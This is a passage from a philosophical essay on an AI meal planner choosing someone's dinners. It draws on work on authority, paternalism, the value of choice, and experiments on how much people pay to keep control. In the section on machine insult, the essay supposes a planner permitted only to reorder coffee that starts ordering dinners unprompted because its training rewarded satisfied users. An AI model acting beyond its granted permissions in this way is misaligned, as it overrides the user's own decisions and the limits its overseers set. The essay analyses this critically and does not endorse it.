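0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

This is higher than 60% only if *p* is more than two-thirds. If she is worse than that at recognising a good planner, she should trust herself, even though a better planner exists. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what Viehoff calls the identifiability condition, which requires a person to be reliable enough at recognising the expert to make up for the expert's own mistakes.

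Viehoff argues that claims to political authority based on moral expertise fail. People can tell whether shoes fit without knowing how to make them, but to judge whether someone is a moral expert, they have to compare her moral views with their own considered views. Citizens who disagree about morality will therefore recognise different experts, and no single expert will have authority over most of them.

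A dinner planner is in a stronger position, because the woman can judge most of its work by her scores and blood tests, much as she would judge a pair of shoes by wearing them. She would have to judge its answers by her own views only on fuzzy questions, such as how much health should count against pleasure. So Viehoff's main argument explains why moral experts don't rule countries, but it doesn't rule out letting a planner with a good record decide what she eats. He makes a more useful point for this case in a footnote, that acting on one's own judgement sometimes matters more than getting the answer right, as in romantic choices. Unlike the passenger on the plane, who had a duty to save a life, the woman has no comparable duty to eat the best available dinner.

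Viehoff borrows from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that authority should serve those who follow it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He argues that an authority must meet two conditions.

- **The normal justification thesis:** the person will conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she tries to follow the authority's directives than if she doesn't.
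- **The independence condition:** on the matter in question, it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself without the authority.

"Reasons that already apply to her" include her allergies, her budget and her love of mushrooms, but not the planner company's wish to sell more fish. The normal justification thesis is close to a test of competence, but it also depends on the person, since a planner whose excellent advice she never follows would fail it. The independence condition is about appropriateness, because it can rule out an authority on some matters however good its directives are. The two conditions give different answers for different parts of the same dinner. Suppose the woman is allergic to peanuts.

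| Question | Would following the planner help her get it right? | Does getting it right matter more than deciding for herself? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sauce contain peanuts? | Yes | Yes |
| How can she keep the week's shopping under £60? | Yes | Probably, unless she enjoys hunting for bargains |
| Which of two dishes will she like more tonight? | Often | It depends on how much she cares about choosing |
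| Should she keep cooking her grandmother's salty stew? | It is hard to say what "right" would mean | No |

Viehoff notes that someone may have authority about reasons of health without having it about other reasons, so it is a mistake to ask whether the planner has authority over dinner as a whole. The planner may be the right one to ask about how much salt the stew contains, while she decides whether eating it is worth the salt.

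The answers also vary from person to person. Someone who thinks of dinner as fuel may be much better off eating well than choosing, so a good planner would satisfy both conditions nearly every night. A keen cook might say that a slightly worse dinner of her own is worth more to her, and neither of them would be mistaken.

This raises a difficulty for using Raz's conditions on their own. Suppose the planner correctly works out that the woman doesn't care about choosing on Thursdays. Thursday's dinner then seems to satisfy both conditions, and the planner would have authority over it without having asked. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected to Raz that someone can have excellent reasons to follow an expert without the expert having any standing to demand it. He is right about Thursdays. Raz's conditions are a good guide to when it would be sensible for the woman to hand over a decision,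 but she still has to hand it over. The independence condition therefore covers only part of appropriateness, because it takes into account how much deciding for herself matters but not who is entitled to settle that question when she and the planner disagree.

### Paternalism when the paternalist is right

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good. It doesn't have to involve force. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher is less than honest with a student about how little philosophical ability the student has. The planner gets things right, so we need an objection to paternalism that doesn't depend on mistakes.

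John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains objections of both kinds. Mill held that society may interfere with conduct that harms others, but that each person is sovereign over what merely concerns himself. Other people may reason with him or beg him to change his mind, but his own good doesn't entitle them to compel him. One of Mill's arguments was that even a very ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. This is a claim about competence, and a planner's record could show it to be false for a particular person and kind of decision. But Mill also wrote that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, not because it is best in itself, and even a very good record couldn't refute that.

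Mill knew that almost everything a person does affects somebody else, so he let society interfere only when someone breaks a definite obligation to another person. If a man spends so extravagantly that he can't support his family, society may punish him for failing his family, but not for the extravagance. By this test, a salty dinner that the woman eats alone is her own business.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing for AI systems designed to help people flourish. On Mill's view, she has that standing when the dinner concerns only her. A company may recommend its dietary targets to her, but it may not adopt them on her behalf.

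But Mill was mainly concerned with compulsion, and the planner doesn't compel anyone. The woman can throw away the ingredients and order a pizza. Even if the company had sent the ingredients free, the planner would still have overstepped.

In *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (2019), the philosopher Carl Fox gives an example that helps show why. Angus has decided to give up smoking but tends to give in when he sees his favourite brand. Every morning his brother Malcolm buys every carton of it in the local shops. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights, and he may even be helping Angus do what he wants. But he treats Angus like a child by working around him instead of talking to him.

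Fox quotes a definition by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin that covers such cases. On her account, A's behaviour towards B is paternalist if it satisfies four conditions:

1. It aims to have (or avoid) an effect on B or on the area in which B is entitled to act.
2. It substitutes A's judgement or action for B's.
3. It concerns B's own interests, or something else that is legitimately under B's control.
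4. A does it because A regards A's own judgement or ability as superior to B's in some respect, or as likely to be.

The unprompted planner satisfies the first three conditions. It also orders the dinners because it predicts that its choices will turn out better than hers, which is at least close to the fourth. None of the conditions requires A to be mistaken. Even if A has better judgement, A has still substituted it for B's in a matter that was B's to decide.

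Shiffrin's definition of paternalism doesn't require the paternalist to act for the other person's good. It therefore covers a philosopher who interrupts a colleague at a conference because he is bungling his answer to an important question, even if she only wants the audience to hear the answer. Fox thinks this is too broad, and that a paternalist must act at least partly for the sake of the person whose decision she takes over. The ordinary meaning of the word supports him. But Fox agrees that the philosopher has wronged her colleague, so the disagreement is about which acts to call paternalism.

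Shiffrin and the philosopher Jonathan Quong think paternalism is insulting because the paternalist treats an adult as unable to manage her own affairs. But if the woman really does plan badly on Thursdays when she is tired, it seems odd that someone could wrong her by noticing. Fox reports David Enoch's argument that we aren't morally entitled to have others think well of us, because they have to form their beliefs on the evidence.

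Fox resolves the puzzle with Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is for being good at something, and recognition respect is for having a certain status, such as being a person with a life of one's own to run. Someone who denies that Serena Williams is a great tennis player is mistaken but hasn't wronged her. But we owe recognition respect to everyone equally, however well they play tennis or plan dinners. The planner may be right to give the woman's Thursday choices a low score, but its accuracy doesn't excuse its failure to recognise that the choices are hers.

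Fox concludes that the insult isn't special to paternalism, because a burglar also fails to recognise that people have rights over what is theirs. He thinks real concern for the other person makes the insult milder, because that concern acknowledges that she matters for her own sake. The wrong can also be very small. If a friend orders for her at a restaurant and chooses well, she may feel a little patronised and then enjoy the meal.

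### Whether a machine can insult someone

These accounts are about people, who have opinions of one another and can care about one another. Nobody has settled whether a planner does either, and it may only have calculated that the lentils would score higher, so it isn't obvious that it can insult anyone.

Michael Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, argues that an AI system can be paternalistic if it pursues a goal, such as improving a user's health, and behaves as if it had an idea of what is good for the user, even if it has no such idea and no intentions. A reviewer suggested that the real paternalist might be a health insurer that makes patients use the app. Kühler compared the app to an older child whose parents have told him to look after his little sister. He says the parents may ultimately be responsible, but the boy is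 also a paternalist when he stops her from doing something.

The comparison is convincing in showing that the planner interferes as the brother does, but less convincing in showing that it insults anyone. The little sister can resent her brother because he could have understood that she had a say, and he can be sorry once he realises that she did. A planner can write an apology and stop ordering dinners, but we don't know whether it is sorry.

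The legal scholar Nicolas Cornell avoids this problem by judging whether an act is paternalistic by what it expresses. In his example, which Fox discusses, a park ranger puts up a sign forbidding people to climb some rocks. The ranger wants to protect rare lichens, but climbers could reasonably think the authorities are claiming to know more about the risks than climbers do. Cornell counts the sign as paternalistic even though the ranger had no such thought. On this view, the message "your dinners are planned" on the kitchen screen could insult the woman whatever is going on inside the planner.

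Fox objects that this makes an act paternalistic just because someone who doesn't know the reasons for it could see it that way. It does seem wrong to keep blaming the ranger after hearing about the lichens. The woman should likewise ask why the planner started ordering without permission, and who could have prevented it.

If the company decided that its customers choose badly and that there was no point in asking them, then the company has insulted the woman, and the planner is only the means, as a rude letter would be. If the company instead found that fewer people bought groceries when asked for permission first, its decision wasn't paternalistic, because it wasn't acting for her good, but it showed the same lack of recognition respect, without any concern for her to soften it. If her daughter turned on automatic ordering out of worry about her health, Fox's view implies a milder insult,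 and the woman should take it up with her daughter.

It is also possible that nobody made the decision. Suppose the planner had permission to reorder coffee, and training that rewarded satisfied users led it to start ordering dinners, which its developers hadn't foreseen. It is hard to say who insulted her, but she can still object because, as Fox himself says, the most important reason to worry about paternalism is that it intrudes on decisions that are a person's own. If she complains and the company leaves the setting on, she can also blame the company for insulting her.

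An insult is also different from the discomfort of being understood too well. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motivations from their interactions, warns that users may feel uncomfortable with how much the system can infer, especially if its conclusions sound critical. If the woman asks the planner why she overspends and it replies that she shops when she is tired, she may not enjoy the answer, but the planner hasn't taken a decision away from her. The paper also notes that AI systems often sound authoritative when they are making subjective judgements, and suggests letting users edit what the systems propose. The planner would leave the decision with her if it wrote "the soup has half as much salt, if that matters to you tonight" instead of "you're having the soup".

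Permission removes most of these complaints, but perhaps not all. Kühler argues that agreeing to use an app doesn't mean agreeing to every way it influences one's choices, which might include quietly leaving certain foods out of its suggestions. He compares this to a friend we have allowed to influence our decisions, who then hides good options from us because he thinks they would do us no good.

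Any planner has to leave out thousands of recipes, though, and the woman wouldn't want a list of them. It makes more sense to ask whose standard the planner is using. If it leaves out peanuts because she is allergic, her instruction on Sunday to take care of the dinners covers that. If it leaves out butter because the company has adopted a target for saturated fat, it should tell her about the target so she can decide whether to keep the butter.

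## What a person gains by choosing for themselves

The woman has the right to choose her own dinner, but she may not want to use it every night. Before she lets the planner choose a week of dinners, she should know what she would give up. She gives up nothing if choosing is only a way to get dinners she likes and the planner is better at that. But if choosing is worth something to her apart from the dinner, she could eat better and still be worse off.

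### Ordering from the menu

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon began his 1986 Oxford lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, with the example of ordering in a restaurant. He wants food he will like, and his response to the menu predicts that fairly well, so he thought it generally good for him that what he is served depends on his response. Scanlon calls this the instrumental, or predictive, value of choice, meaning its value as a way to get a result one will like.

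How much of this value a choice has depends on the conditions and on who else could choose. Scanlon is worse at predicting what he will enjoy if he knows little about the cuisine, is drunk, or wants to impress his companions with his French or his ability to swallow very spicy food. In an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he is more likely to enjoy his meal if one of them orders. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, gives the simpler case of a menu in Chinese, a language he can't read.

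Suppose that in his usual restaurant he picks a dish he likes nine times out of ten, and a friend ordering for him would do so six times out of ten. Choosing for himself then gains him three good dinners in ten. If in the exotic restaurant he would succeed four times out of ten and the friend seven, choosing for himself loses him three. The instrumental value of choosing for himself can therefore change from positive to negative even when what he wants stays the same.

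This makes it harder to defend choosing one's own meals. Later in the lectures, Scanlon remarks that he wants to choose his own food "largely because" his choices are good indicators of what will please him. If a planner predicts what will please him better than his own choices do, he loses that reason. The planner is like the sophisticated friend, but it is available every night and can account for what is in the fridge.

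The reason doesn't disappear entirely. In Chen and colleagues' film study, people predicted their own ratings better than the machines did, so the woman shouldn't assume she has lost her advantage until her own trial shows it. A planner also learns from her choices. In an experiment, Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people convey their preferences to an AI better by making choices than by writing instructions. As few as two choices predicted what a person wanted as well as a written prompt did. Participants often misjudged which method worked better and picked the less accurate one. Two choices are unlikely to be enough for something as varied as dinner, but the result suggests that the woman should keep choosing now and then even after the planner has overtaken her, because her choices are a good source of information about her taste.

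That is a reason for her to choose perhaps one dinner a week, but she would need a different reason to choose the other six.

### Presents, furniture and pride

Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though letting her choose it would be a better way to find one she likes. He wants the present to reflect his feelings about her and the thought he has given to the occasion. He called this the demonstrative value of choice, meaning the value of having a result express one's own taste, care or judgement. In 2013 he renamed it "representational" value.

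He also wants to choose the furniture and pictures for his home himself, though a decorator or an art expert might do it better, and even to write his own lectures, though a talented graduate student might improve on them. He feels this even more strongly about his career and how to live.

Sometimes people don't want a result to express anything about them. If a friend and a stranger apply for the same job, Scanlon might prefer that someone else decide, so that nobody can take the result to show whether he values loyalty or merit more. His later essay mentions the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, whom a guard forces to choose which of her children will live. It would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because then the result could not have suggested that she loved one child more.

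Scanlon's last kind of value is symbolic, the value of being recognised as someone able to choose. It arises where people expect adults to make a certain kind of decision themselves unless they aren't competent to. Scanlon might order for himself even among friends who know the food better, because asking for help would be a public admission that he knows little about food, wine and foreign cultures. Teenagers may feel humiliated if their mothers insist on choosing their clothes, even when the clothes are nice.

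Symbolic value concerns the chooser's standing in her own eyes and other people's. She can lose it without anyone wronging her, whereas the insult discussed in the previous section is something one party does to another. How much she loses depends partly on whether anyone asked her. *The concise argument* (Frith, 2022), an editorial on choice in medicine, reports Tom Walker's view that a patient gets the symbolic value from being offered the choice, whether or not she takes it up. On this view, the woman who tells the planner on Sunday to take care of the dinners keeps nearly all the symbolic value, but the woman whose planner starts unprompted does not. Walker's view is less convincing in Scanlon's restaurant, where the waiter hands everyone a menu and a diner would be embarrassed to pass hers to a friend.

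Symbolic value also depends on custom. If most adults let planners choose their lunches, nobody will think less of someone who does, much as nobody now thinks less of a driver who follows directions from a phone. Custom has a harder time removing demonstrative value. However common automatic presents become, a present that a program chooses for Scanlon's wife won't show that he remembered what she likes.

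### Which meals are worth choosing

With the instrumental reason mostly gone, meals differ a great deal in how much reason is left to choose them.

| Meal | Demonstrative value | Symbolic value |
|---|---|---|
| A sandwich at her desk on a Tuesday | Almost none | Almost none, since nobody notices who chose it |
| Dinner for a friend who has just lost his job | High, because it shows she has thought about him | Some, because guests expect a host to have planned the meal |
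| Her grandmother's stew on her grandmother's birthday | High, because it shows that she remembers | Little |
| A religious fast | High, because keeping it expresses her faith | Some, because her community trusts adults to keep it themselves |
| Ordering at a dinner with new colleagues | Little | Some, for the same reason as in Scanlon's restaurant |

Usually the value depends on only part of the decision. The woman could ask the planner whether her friend has ever mentioned disliking fennel, and the dinner would still show her care for him. She could let it remind her of her grandmother's birthday, as a calendar would. But if it put the stew on the menu every year without her having thought of it, serving the dish would not be an act of remembering. Her religion sets the dates and rules of the fast, so she has little to choose except whether to keep it. The planner may look up the time of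 sunset. But if it simply delivered no food that day without telling her why, she wouldn't be fasting, because she wouldn't have chosen to go hungry.

Choosing a sandwich is different because the choice isn't meant to show anything. If the planner picks one the woman likes, it is hard to name anything she has lost, though a man who takes pride in packing his own lunches would lose something. Losing a choice can also be unpleasant even when making it has no value. Moor imagined a computer that decides which shoe a person should put on first. Nobody cares about making that decision, but he thought such a pointless intrusion would make life much worse. The low value of choosing a sandwich gives the woman a reason to hand the decision over, but that doesn't justify anyone else in taking it from her.

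Most meals are more like the sandwich than the stew, so demonstrative and symbolic value give her little reason to keep choosing on ordinary days, though they give her strong reasons on a few days a year.

### One person's value and a rule for everyone

People disagree about what a choice is worth even when the stakes are the same. Scanlon's example is the buzzer that sounds in a car until the driver fastens the seat belt. Some people resent the buzzer as a real loss of freedom, but he considers the loss trivial and thinks he is better off with it.

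He therefore separates two ways of valuing a choice. Its "fully individualized value" is what it is worth to a particular person, given how much she cares about the options, how much she cares about being the one to choose, and how well she would choose. This is the value she ought to put on the choice, so she can be mistaken about it. For example, someone who insists on choosing the wine and regrets it every time probably values that choice too highly.

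The "normalized value" of a choice is the rough value that people assign to that whole category of choices when they argue about rules and institutions. Scanlon says we take it for granted that it is very important for people to choose what they wear and whom they live with, and much less important for them to choose what others wear or eat. Some people would disagree, but whoever writes a rule has to rely on rough values like these because they don't know what each person's choices are worth to that person.

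The woman deciding about her own dinners can use the individualised value. If she doesn't care what she eats on Tuesdays, she can let the planner choose. The company deciding whether its planner may order without asking is writing a rule for all its customers, so it should use the normalised value. Choosing one's own food seems to belong with choosing one's own clothes. The planner should therefore ask first, even if half the customers would be happy for it to order without asking.

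AI challenges this argument somewhat, because a planner with years of records might be able to estimate how much each customer cares about choosing, so the company could ask only those who care. But if the estimate is wrong, a customer who never gets the question has no easy way to correct it, and sending the question takes almost no effort. A company that asked only some adults would also be treating the others as people whose say doesn't count, which is what people object to when they care about symbolic value.

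### Things that have to be one's own doing

Scanlon didn't claim that his list of three values was complete. In 1999, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik described two cases in which a machine does something better than a person but still spoils it, and one of them doesn't fit easily into Scanlon's list.

In *Computers in control*, Kuflik imagines a system called Gift-Perfect that holds information about everyone its owner loves. The owner types "birthday gift for Mom", and the system works out what she doesn't yet have and would enjoy, orders it, and pays from the owner's account. Kuflik thinks this would miss much of the point of giving a present, which should reflect some involvement by the giver. Effort alone isn't enough, though, since a man may go to great lengths to find a present he would like himself without ever thinking about the person who will get it.

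The result matters too. In O. Henry's story *The Gift of the Magi*, two people each give up something precious to buy the other a present, and each present is useless because of what its recipient gave up. Kuflik points out that if results didn't matter, the story would be silly instead of sad.

This example is Scanlon's anniversary present with a machine making the choice, and it has the same limits. A couple who publish a wedding list have chosen their own presents, but few guests feel that this makes giving one pointless. Little seems to be lost, either, if Gift-Perfect picks the soap for a colleague's leaving party. The more a present is supposed to show the giver's attention to the recipient, the more is lost when the system chooses it, and the loss is greatest if the mother believes that her son chose the present himself.

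Kuflik's other case is a computer that solves the daily crossword faster and more accurately than its owner can. Using it would be absurd, because the point of a crossword is to solve it yourself. The activity is worth doing for its own sake. Its value isn't instrumental, because nobody wants a completed grid, and it isn't quite demonstrative, since the owner may throw the finished puzzle away without showing it to anyone. Some people find planning meals a chore, but others enjoy it in the same way. They read recipe books in bed and like working out how to use up half a cabbage, and a planner that did this perfectly would take away their hobby.

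Kuflik concludes from the two cases that "our lives cannot be meaningfully lived by others", human or machine, and that we need to use our own abilities and connect with other people at least to some extent. This seems right, but it doesn't determine which activities the woman should keep. She could use her abilities in her work and her garden, connect with her friends by cooking for them on Saturdays, and leave the other dinners to the planner without making her life any less her own.

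Lenman (2001), in *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, claims more broadly that the value of many goods depends on how they are made and on the part people play in making them. He starts with art and conversation. If we learned that a machine had written a great new poem, and could write a thousand more in a few minutes, he thinks the poem might still move us but would not interest us in the same way. He then applies the idea to work, with an example about meals.

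Lenman describes an extended family living in a cave in a perfect climate, where the only work is making meals. As they get better at it, there is less work to do. They can let a few people do it all while everyone eats equally, or they can share it so that everyone works a little. Lenman argues that sharing is better for everybody, even those who would otherwise be idle, because a meal a person helped to make is a different good from an identical meal they did not help to make. Guests are not a counterexample, because they bring wine and return the invitation. He compares the idle family members to the only person at a dinner who did not bring a dish.

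The argument is weaker against the woman's planner than it first seems. The planner chooses the dinners and orders the ingredients, but she still cooks, so she has a share in making every dinner. The argument would apply better to a machine that also did the cooking. Much of the discomfort in Lenman's examples also comes from contributing nothing to other people, and the woman cooks only for herself.

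Lenman considers a similar doubt about cars, where a buyer may care only about safety, speed and style. He replies that the human contribution may make little difference to the value of any one car, but a large difference to the value of everything a person consumes over a lifetime. The same could be true of handing over decisions. The woman loses almost nothing by handing over one lunch, but someone who handed over every lunch, present, holiday and conversation might lose a great deal, even if no single step seemed important. Whether she loses it depends on what she does instead. If the planner saves her two hours a week and she spends them cooking for her neighbours, she contributes more than before.

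### Practice in choosing

All the values so far belong to a particular choice. In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that a lifetime of choosing also develops the chooser. He gives three reasons not to simply follow custom, even though it is evidence of what other people have learned. First, their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. Second, they may have read it correctly, but the custom may not suit the person choosing. Third, even if the custom is good and suits that person, following it merely because it is the custom gives them no practice in judging what is best or in wanting it. Mill says that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only in making a choice, and that these faculties, like muscles, improve only with use.

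A planner with plenty of experience, a good record and years of the woman's own data can answer the first two reasons. The third applies to the planner as much as to custom, even if the planner's record is perfect. Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the stunted people of his own day for them.

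The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reads Mill differently. His *Liberal AI* (2026) emphasises an argument for freedom of choice, found in Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, that rests on what people know. He proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that help people overcome missing information and biases, such as a tendency to ignore future costs to themselves. He thinks these systems can improve people's lives while preserving their autonomy, because people may always choose otherwise. He also warns that the systems could be manipulative and wants legal safeguards.

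Brendan McCord replied in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that Sunstein leaves out half of Mill. McCord notes that Sunstein himself calls the words of *On Liberty* epistemic and its music romantic, but then addresses only the epistemic argument. In McCord's example, a woman accepts a Choice Engine's recommendation and gets a better car than she would have picked, but she hasn't weighed anything or asked herself what she wants. Doing this once is trivial. If she does it for every important choice over ten years, she can still opt out, but she no longer has the judgement that would make opting out worth much. The less she practises, the wider the gap between her judgement and the engine's, and the more sensible it becomes to defer.

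McCord is right about Mill, whose third reason doesn't depend on the chooser knowing best. Whether the harm happens is an empirical question. McCord cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments but 17% lower on exams they took without it. That is good evidence that people can produce better work while learning less. But the students were there to learn and needed the skill for the exam. The woman has been choosing dinners for decades, and it isn't clear that she faces any similar test. She needs enough judgement to notice if the planner gets worse, and perhaps to manage without it. That takes much less judgement than choosing better than the planner does.

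Mill's wording also suggests that this is a matter of degree, since he says people exercise these qualities in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves. If she hands over weekday dinners, she still decides most of her conduct herself, and she may have more energy for decisions that demand more judgement, such as whether to change jobs. McCord's worry is much more serious for someone who hands over the decision about the job as well.

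Loss of judgement is also a bad effect of the planner, so avoiding it is part of the larger standard that a competent machine has to meet. Engineers could design the planner to avoid it. The planner might show the woman two dishes, ask her to guess which she will prefer, and only then make its own prediction. She would then get more practice than she does now by cooking whatever comes to mind. A redesign like this would not help Gift-Perfect, because an improved version would still choose the present.

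### Reasons for not choosing

Choosing takes time. If the woman spends ten minutes a day deciding what to eat, that adds up to about 60 hours a year, some of it when she is tired and would rather think about something else. More options can also mean more worry about having picked the wrong one. Frith writes in an editorial that choice is not a good in itself, and that offering patients a wider range of choices is often not the best way to improve their care.

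Sunstein argues in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that people often don't wish to choose, and that an institution that makes them do so overrides that wish. Forced choice also uses up limited attention, which he compares to a tax that is sometimes high. This is a useful warning to anyone impressed by Mill's argument. If the planner's makers refused to let it choose her dinners because choosing would be good for her, they would be substituting their judgement for hers about how to spend her evenings. They may tell her about the risk of losing practice, but whether to use the planner is her decision.

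People also let others choose for reasons other than saving effort. Someone who plans every dinner is never surprised by one. Many people enjoy a restaurant where the chef decides what they eat, or a visit to a friend who cooks whatever looked good at the market, partly because someone else chose the meal.

However, some of that pleasure depends on who is choosing. When a friend cooks for her, his choice has demonstrative value for both of them because it shows he remembered that she loves mushrooms. The planner also has a record of this, but few people would feel cared for in the same way when it suggested risotto. So even if she happily lets her friends choose, she may not be equally happy to let a planner do it, although she probably wouldn't notice the difference with an everyday sandwich.

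## Why people resist having others or machines decide for them

Suppose the planner's makers now ask permission first. A message on the kitchen screen offers to take over the woman's dinners, and she declines. She might have any of three reasons. She may doubt that the planner would choose well. She may dislike losing control of her dinners to anyone, even a friend who cooks better than she does. Or she may object only to a machine choosing, and be happy to let the friend do it.

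The right response depends on why she refuses. A good trial may remove her doubt, but it won't change a dislike of losing control. A company that treats every refusal as doubt will keep sending her test results she doesn't dispute. Asking her isn't a reliable way to find out the reason, since she may not know it herself, and "I don't think it would work for me" is easier to say than "I don't want anyone telling me what to eat".

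### An experiment to separate the reasons

Researchers could first ask the woman how often she picks a dinner she enjoys. Suppose she says 60% of the time. They could then offer to let a friend choose for her, and find the lowest success rate she would accept from the friend. Finally, they could make the same offer with a planner instead of the friend. The results might look like this, using invented numbers.

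| Her reason for refusing | Lowest success rate she accepts from the friend | Lowest success rate she accepts from the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt alone | 60% | 60% |
| Dislike of losing control to anyone | 70% | 70% |
| Objection to machines | 60% | 70% |
| Dislike of losing control and objection to machines | 70% | 80% |

If doubt is her only reason, she hands over the choice as soon as she believes that the other decider does at least as well as she does. Anything she demands beyond that is a price she puts on something else:

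lowest rate she accepts from the planner = her own rate + price of control + extra price for a machine

The method works only if she believes the success rates. The offers also have to be real, because people can easily say they would refuse an offer that they would accept when busy. And the friend and the planner should have the same amount of information about her. Otherwise she may prefer the friend because he knows more about her, which is a reason to do with competence.

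### Reactance

People feel what the psychologist Jack Brehm named reactance when someone threatens or removes a freedom they thought they had. They want the freedom back, find the option they are losing more attractive, and may do the opposite of what the other person wants. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) describes reactance as rebelling against commands that deny people a choice.

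So when the woman sees "lentil soup" on her kitchen screen, she may want pizza more than she did that morning, even if she would gladly have chosen the soup herself. This could distort a test of the planner, because she might rate the soup 6 when the planner imposes it and 8 when she chooses it. This is less of a problem in her ten-week trial, because she agreed to have a coin toss determine who plans each week.

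Reactance depends on what people expect to be free to do. A passenger on a long flight may not mind getting the same dinner as everyone else, because she never expected to choose. Someone who grew up with a planner might feel the same about dinner at home because she is used to it, so we couldn't tell from her calm whether the planner ever had permission.

Reactance can't explain every refusal, though. A woman who declines a polite offer to decide for her hasn't lost any freedom, and nobody is trying to take it from her. If people pay to go on choosing even when they are free to keep the choice or hand it over, they must also value control for some other reason.

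### What people pay to keep a choice

Economists have tried to measure in money how much people value deciding for themselves. This is difficult because people who keep a choice may simply think they will choose well. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) therefore asked participants for their beliefs before offering them the choice.

Each participant had a partner who would take a different quiz. The participant looked at questions from both quizzes for 15 seconds each, and estimated how likely she was to answer her own correctly and how likely her partner was to answer his. She learned only afterwards that she would choose repeatedly between two bets. One paid $20 if she later got a certain question right, and the other paid $20 if her partner did so on a certain question of his. Someone who overrates herself will bet on herself too often, but she has no financial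 reason to bet on herself when her own estimates favour her partner.

Going by their estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of what they expected to earn from the bets.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), the working paper behind the article, gives more detail on 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware. In the three main versions of the experiment, people saw their own two estimates on the screen as they chose. They bet on themselves in 59.9% of cases, compared with the 56.3% predicted from their estimates. Another 22 people, who gave no estimates and saw the quiz questions instead, bet on themselves in 64.9% of cases. The researchers think that seeing the two numbers side by side made people reluctant to pick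 the worse bet so openly.

Participants kept control mainly when it cost them little. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, against a predicted 53.8%. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they nearly always took the better bet. Keeping control cost them an average of $0.62 to $1.19, depending on how the researchers calculated it, which is equivalent to lowering their chance of winning the $20 prize by three to six percentage points.

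Participants differed widely, which the average hides. By the stricter calculation, 45 of the 69 who followed a consistent rule paid nothing for control, 18 paid about $3 for it on average, and six paid to avoid it. If people feel the same way about dinner, many would let a planner choose once they believed it was slightly better at it than they were, while a minority would want it to be much better.

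Betting on one's own quiz answer isn't quite the same as making a choice, however. A participant who bets on herself might enjoy earning the money through her own knowledge, even if she didn't care who makes decisions.

In the experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, participants had no knowledge to draw on. The researchers analysed the results of fifty people in London, who spent 120 rounds trying to pick the better of two coloured shapes. They had been told to look for rules, "if any", that made some shapes better, but there were none, so everyone was right half the time. In each of the next 120 rounds, participants saw an adviser's success rate and fee, then either chose a shape themselves or let the adviser choose. A correct choice was worth £10 in half of these rounds, and a wrong choice cost £10 in the other half.

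In the rounds with gains, choosing for oneself was worth £5 on average, so someone who cared only about money would have delegated in the half of the rounds where the adviser's choice was worth more than that after the fee. Participants delegated in only 29% of rounds. They kept the choice in 47% of the rounds where delegating would have paid better, but delegated in only 5% of those where choosing would have paid better. The average participant was equally willing to delegate or choose when the adviser was worth £8.15, so a free adviser had to be right about 81% of the time to be as attractive as guessing.

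Overconfidence explains some of the price participants put on control. They thought they were right 57% of the time, and correcting for this belief reduces the price from £3.15 to £2.50. In the rounds with losses, the corrected price was £3.53, though the difference between gains and losses could easily be due to chance. Participants actually gave up less money, about 70p a round, because most rounds weren't close to the point of indifference.

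Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also asked participants how accurately they had delegated, and their estimates were close to correct on average. The researchers conclude that people knew they were losing money and did it anyway. That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, since someone can know that she gets about a quarter of these decisions wrong without knowing which ones they are or that nearly all her mistakes are of the same kind.

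Converted to the same scale, participants gave up three to six percentage points to keep control in the quiz experiment and about 25 in the shapes experiment. The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why the figures are so far apart. The London participants may not have believed the success rates, and they may have wanted to keep testing hunches about the shapes. They also knew their advisers were computer algorithms, so part of the 25 points may reflect an objection to machines. We can't tell how much without a comparison group that had human advisers.

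Two further experiments make it less likely that the value people place on control comes from one odd design. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) used a different method and also found that people value the right to decide beyond what it earns them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an "authority game" in which a principal could delegate a decision to an agent. Principals often kept the decision even when this was worse for both of them. The experimenters thought this was mainly because people dislike being overruled. The woman might well feel that way if she asked for fish and the planner ordered chicken.

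None of these experiments involves anything like the demonstrative value that Scanlon described, because nobody expresses taste or affection by picking a random shape. It is therefore surprising that people pay to keep control at all. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people have learned to like choosing because their own choices usually suit them better, and that they still like it when it no longer benefits them. They also suggest that the outcome of delegating may seem more uncertain. But when Owens and colleagues gave some participants extra information about their partners, the amount participants paid for control didn't fall at the individual level.

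### Do people enjoy what they chose more?

People might pay for control because choosing something makes them enjoy it more. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite several studies in which people valued things they had chosen more highly than identical things someone else had chosen for them. If this holds for food, the woman's scores for her own weeks include some enjoyment that comes from having chosen the food herself. That enjoyment is real, so it should count, and a planner that scores higher in her trial does so despite this advantage for her own weeks.

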